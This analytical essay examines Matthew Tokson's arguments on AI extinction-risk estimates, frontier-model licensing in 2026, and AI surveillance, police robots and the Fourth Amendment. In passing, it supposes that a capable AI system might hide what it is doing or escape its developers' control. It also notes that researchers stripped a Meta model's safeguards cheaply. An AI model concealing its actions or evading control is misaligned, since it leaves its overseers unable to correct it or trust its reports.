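In his Lawfare essay, Tokson responds to two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that no sound method supports the estimates of extinction risk that people cite in policy debates. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but nothing comparable to extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from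 asteroids using a physical model, but no such model exists for AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38 percent.

Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is identical except for never giving an event less than a 1 percent chance. Under a standard scoring rule, telling them apart reliably would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

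Tokson replies that this last principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also says that a majority of AI experts in one survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. This somewhat overstates the result. In the large survey of AI researchers published in January 2024, the share giving at least 10 percent ranged from about 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such surveys, partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond.

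Tokson is right that a lack of precise numbers is no reason for governments to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise. They want policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase that risk. They leave the argument for this claim to a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether restrictions would raise or lower it.

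Tokson also thinks the probability of human extinction from AI can be roughly estimated. He divides the scenario into three parts: someone builds super-capable AI, the AI is misaligned, and it drives humanity extinct. History provides some evidence about each. Machines already outperform people at chess and Go, existing AI systems have misbehaved in many ways, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. To get the overall estimate, according to Tokson, one "needs only to multiply" the probabilities of the three parts.

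Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, which Tokson does not mention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that super-capable AI has a 50 percent chance of being built, a 40 percent chance of being misaligned if it is built, and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it is misaligned. The probability that all three happen is then 2 percent.

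Tokson's evidence does not quite provide these conditional figures. A sorting program that deletes its data shows that weak systems can go wrong, but the calculation depends on the failure rate of super-capable ones. That rate could be lower, because developers learn from their mistakes, or higher, because a more capable system could hide what it was doing. The invasive species he mentions are also an imperfect guide, because their victims could not foresee the threat or regulate it.

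Errors also multiply, so if each of the three invented figures could be half or twice as large, the answer could be anywhere from 0.25 to 16 percent. The method is still useful for finding where two people disagree, but its answer is too imprecise to settle the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor.

### SB 1047 and the case for regulating uses

In the same essay, Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, less than two weeks after the essay appeared. One of his objections was that the bill applied to the largest models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a more modest law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

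Newsom's objection is close to the general argument for regulating uses. Narayanan and Kapoor make that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), pointing out that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email may look like ordinary marketing, so the best defenses, such as email filters, operate where the attack happens. Narayanan and Kapoor favor making society more resilient to misuse, and they warn that restricting who can build AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

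This argument works well for everyday harms like fraud, but less well for the influenza example, where a single success could be disastrous, or for a system that escapes its developers' control before anyone has put it to use.

In 2026, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that any administration could use control over AI licenses as a political tool, whatever the licensing system's designers intended. The institute prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that OpenAI and Anthropic have given early access to their models since 2024. Tokson worries about unchecked executive power in his work on surveillance, so he has reason to take this objection seriously, but the licensing proposal contains few safeguards against such misuse.

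### Licensing in all but name

Federal policy in 2026 has moved toward government review of new models, though not in the form Arbel and colleagues proposed. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking and other cyber capabilities. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

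Arbel and colleagues wanted a mandatory system that began before development and also covered discrimination and transparency. The order covers only cyber capabilities and applies near the end of development. Still, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

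The government soon went further than the order. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export controls fit the case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the decision was arbitrary and came after release. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

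These events support both sides. They bear out the James Madison Institute's fear of political discretion, but they also show that officials can block a model without any licensing law. A statute could at least require published standards. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the new framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

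## What does he think AI policing does to political power, and what should courts do?

Tokson argues that AI surveillance and policing weaken the checks on executive power and so push governments toward authoritarian rule. He makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Journal of Constitutional Law* published in October 2025. He had summarized it for Lawfare that May in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*. The 2024 article on systemic regulation had already listed totalitarianism among the risks of AI.

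### Fewer people who can refuse

Tokson's argument starts with the police's reliance on human officers. A police chief who wants to break up a lawful protest has to find enough officers willing to do it, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. If cameras identify the protesters and robots disperse them, the chief needs only the people who run the machines. Tokson writes that, in the extreme case, one person could dominate an area without any human supporters.

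His example of refusal is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked if he was ashamed, he backed down. Tokson argues that a machine would have followed its orders and would not have exposed them afterwards.

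AI also makes it easier to find political opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* points out that bulk location and browsing records are of limited use if a human analyst has to read each one. AI can combine millions of them into an account of someone's life. People who expect the government to identify them are less likely to organize. Tokson adds that pervasive cameras could give police probable cause to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking. Officials could then use political reasons to decide whom to arrest, and officers could search anyone they arrested.

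The claim that machines simply obey is too strong. Developers can train a system to refuse, though this may offer little protection, since researchers removed a Meta model's safeguards for about $200. Companies can also refuse, but a government can change suppliers more easily than it can replace a police force. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a report for Congress, mentions a dispute in which Anthropic reportedly tried to keep the federal government from using its AI for mass domestic surveillance.

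### The evidence from China and the United States

Analysts estimate that China has over half the world's surveillance cameras, and many of them use facial recognition. In Xinjiang, according to Tokson, cameras at checkpoints match the faces of Uyghurs, a persecuted ethnic group, to photographs police took at mandatory "health checks". The system registers when a Uyghur reaches the edge of their neighborhood. Elsewhere in China, semi-autonomous robots patrol public places and follow wanted people until officers arrive.

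The American examples are milder. Police in Chicago and New York have networks of thousands of cameras and can search the footage for a particular car or item of clothing. Hundreds of state and local agencies use facial recognition. New York has deployed robot dogs and a 400-pound patrol robot, and Tokson counted about a dozen other departments using the same model of patrol robot. More recently, ICE, the federal immigration agency, added 24 AI applications, including tools to review social media, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology*.

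Xinjiang shows what an autocracy can do with AI, but it isn't evidence that AI turns democracies into autocracies, because China was a one-party state long before it had these cameras. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. This is more relevant to his claim, but a government that buys cameras may also be jailing organizers, which could itself reduce protests. He shows that American police are adopting the technology, but he does not identify a U.S. city that became less democratic as a result. The example of the South Korean soldiers shows that human reluctance can matter, but it did not involve AI.

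There is better American evidence of ordinary abuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents drivers suing over license plate cameras, says police have used them to stalk former partners. It also cites an Associated Press investigation that found the federal government monitored millions of drivers to justify pretextual traffic stops. But individual officers committed some of these abuses, which is a different problem from a ruler no longer needing officers.

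Other researchers support part of the mechanism. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance, and that such surveillance is spreading in democracies too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is more skeptical, arguing that people who fear their government hide what they think, so a system trained on their behavior learns from evasive and censored signals and makes false predictions. This is a good objection to software meant to predict disloyalty, but a weaker one to a camera that only records who attended a march.

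### A theory about power

Most Fourth Amendment scholars think the amendment's main purpose is to protect privacy. Under the anti-authoritarian theory, a central purpose is to prevent concentrated, unchecked executive power.

The theory has some basis in history. In 1761 the Boston lawyer James Otis argued against writs of assistance, which let British customs officers search almost any building for smuggled goods. The Cato Institute's *From Writs to Wires* credits Otis with helping lay the groundwork for the Fourth Amendment. He objected partly because officers could pick their own targets. But they were also searching people's homes, so this history also supports a privacy theory.

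Other scholars had applied the idea to new technology before Tokson did. Ferguson (2022), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, recommends assuming that the government will abuse any new surveillance power and designing checks accordingly. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* treats privacy as a public good that the amendment secures against arbitrary power, "whether human or robotic". That reading would affect who can challenge a search in court, because people can now generally do so only if the search violated their own expectation of privacy.

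The privacy and anti-authoritarian theories often lead to the same conclusion. Months of phone location records, for example, reveal intimate facts about people and also give the police power over them. But suppose a city installs cameras that detect jaywalking. The system deletes all other footage within seconds and keeps a list of violations, which soon includes most adults in the city. The mayor's office decides which violations to pursue, and it pursues the organizers of a protest against the mayor.

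Under the *Carpenter* factors, a court focused on privacy would probably find no search here, since the city keeps very little data, the data reveals almost nothing intimate, and everyone crossed the street in public view. On the anti-authoritarian theory, the system is dangerous even if the list is accurate, because a few officials can have almost anyone arrested.

Existing law would help the organizers somewhat. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer's motive does not make a stop unreasonable if there was probable cause, so their Fourth Amendment claim would probably fail. But *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) lets people sue under the First Amendment over a retaliatory arrest for something police usually ignore, and the Supreme Court's example was jaywalking. The city's list would help the organizers prove retaliation by showing how many other jaywalkers the police left alone. They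 would still have to sue after the arrests, when the protest might already be over.

### What courts say about public cameras

The closest real cases involve automated license plate readers, which photograph every passing car. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of May 2026, federal courts had generally rejected Fourth Amendment challenges to them. Judges reasoned that license plates are in plain view and that the databases reveal less than the phone records in *Carpenter*. In Norfolk, Virginia, a judge upheld the city's 176 cameras in January but warned that they could violate people's rights in the future, according to WHRO (2026). The cameras had recorded one plaintiff's location 475 times in four months, or about four times a day, compared with about a hundred times a day in *Carpenter*.

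Other judges have given similar warnings without saying where the limit is. The clearest limit so far comes from the federal appeals court covering Maryland and Virginia, which held that Baltimore could not film much of the city from the air for 12 hours a day without a warrant.

The same report discusses chatbot histories, which could also reveal dissent. In 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect only by his online username, but he had told an undercover agent that he asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had asked that question. Federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their conversations with chatbots.

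The Congressional Research Service links to Tokson's article twice, both times in an opening survey of commentary and definitions. Its legal analysis relies on the usual privacy cases and does not use his theory.

The report also came out before *Chatrie*, which Kerr thinks puts many existing surveillance practices in question, according to TeachPrivacy. In the fall, a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, threw out evidence from a database run by Flock, a maker of plate readers. Constantin (2026) reported in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* that a deputy had looked up a car because it had a California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. Hill called this kind of monitoring "indiscriminate mass surveillance", which is close to Tokson's language.

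On November 10 Tokson published another Lawfare essay, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026). According to its summary, recent cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional, which was optimistic given the earlier rulings. Later that month, Alabama judge Bill Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026).

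### His rules for cameras and robots

According to *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, police use AI camera networks mainly to watch live, search old footage, and receive alerts about unusual activity. Tokson wants judges to oversee these networks, but not necessarily to require an individualized warrant. Police might be allowed to search old footage after someone reports a crime, so long as they look only at places or people obviously implicated. Courts or legislatures could limit such searches to serious crimes and forbid the AI from generating crime reports itself, which would rule out the jaywalking system.

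He also wants judges to assume that AI systems will become pervasive and that police will use them aggressively. That approach has some support in *Carpenter*, where the Court said its rule had to account for more sophisticated systems already in development. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that *Carpenter* and *Jones* already make AI analysis of citywide camera footage a search. If so, courts can reach much of Tokson's result without a new theory.

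His relaxed standard is harder to fit into existing law. The Court has allowed some programs without individual suspicion, such as sobriety checkpoints, but in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it rejected checkpoints meant to catch ordinary criminals. The footage searches Tokson would allow would at least follow a reported crime, but a court would probably still need a new exception to the warrant requirement to approve them.

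Tokson would never let a police robot use deadly force to defend itself. Courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done at the scene, allowing for fear and split-second decisions, but a robot feels no fear and is property. Even when a civilian's life is in danger, he thinks a human operator should normally direct any deadly force. He would also sharply limit robots' use of non-deadly force and revise the rules that let officers frisk people or check a house for attackers to protect themselves. This is a natural application of existing law, since the usual justification for these powers is the officer's safety.

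Tokson thinks judges should consider whether a human controlled a robot when they decide whether its use of force was reasonable. That factor would have favored the police in Dallas in 2016, when they used a remote-controlled robot to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. But it may not do much against authoritarianism, because one loyal operator directing a thousand robots would count as human control, and the chief would still need only that one person to obey. People also defer to machines. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* opens with the example of Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a purse thief in Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

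Tokson would also have judges consider whether civilians helped write the rules for the robots. Local boards might decide which crimes AI systems may police, hear complaints, or approve whole programs. A board with real authority would add people who can refuse, as his theory calls for. But treating civilian involvement as a constitutional factor conflicts with *Whren*, where the Court refused to let Fourth Amendment protection vary with local police practices. The same use of force could be reasonable in a town with a board and unreasonable in a town without one. A legislature could create the boards without raising this problem.

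### Safety, bias and the limits of judges

ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023), from a technology think tank, predicts that wider adoption of police technology would solve more crimes, save lives and make officers safer. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) notes that robots can keep officers out of danger. Tokson's rules would preserve some of these benefits, since detectives could still use footage to investigate a murder. But a ban on AI-generated crime reports could stop a camera from alerting police to a man carrying a gun toward a school. His Lawfare essay does not estimate how many crimes his rules would leave unsolved or unprevented.

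Automation might also make policing fairer, because a speed camera that tickets every speeding car does so regardless of the driver's race. But the ACLU of Colorado's *Law Enforcement in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that police AI embeds and perpetuates racial bias, and Tokson points out that facial recognition has been less accurate for women and for several minority groups. Better training data could reduce those errors, but it would not address his main concern. A system that punishes every violation removes discretion, but if it detects every violation and an official chooses which ones to punish, discretion moves from many officers to one office.

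Judges may be poorly placed to supervise AI policing. They usually see one defendant's case at a time, after the surveillance has happened, and the good-faith exception may leave that defendant without a remedy. The exclusionary rule also does nothing for people whom officials watch or intimidate but never prosecute. And a ruling against someone who already controls an automated police force is useful only if that person obeys it, so Tokson wants courts to act early.

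*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* says it would be easier and better for lawmakers to settle some of these questions in advance. So far they have done little. The Trump administration's March 2026 recommendations to Congress on AI range from child safety to electricity rates, but The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that they never mention the Fourth Amendment.
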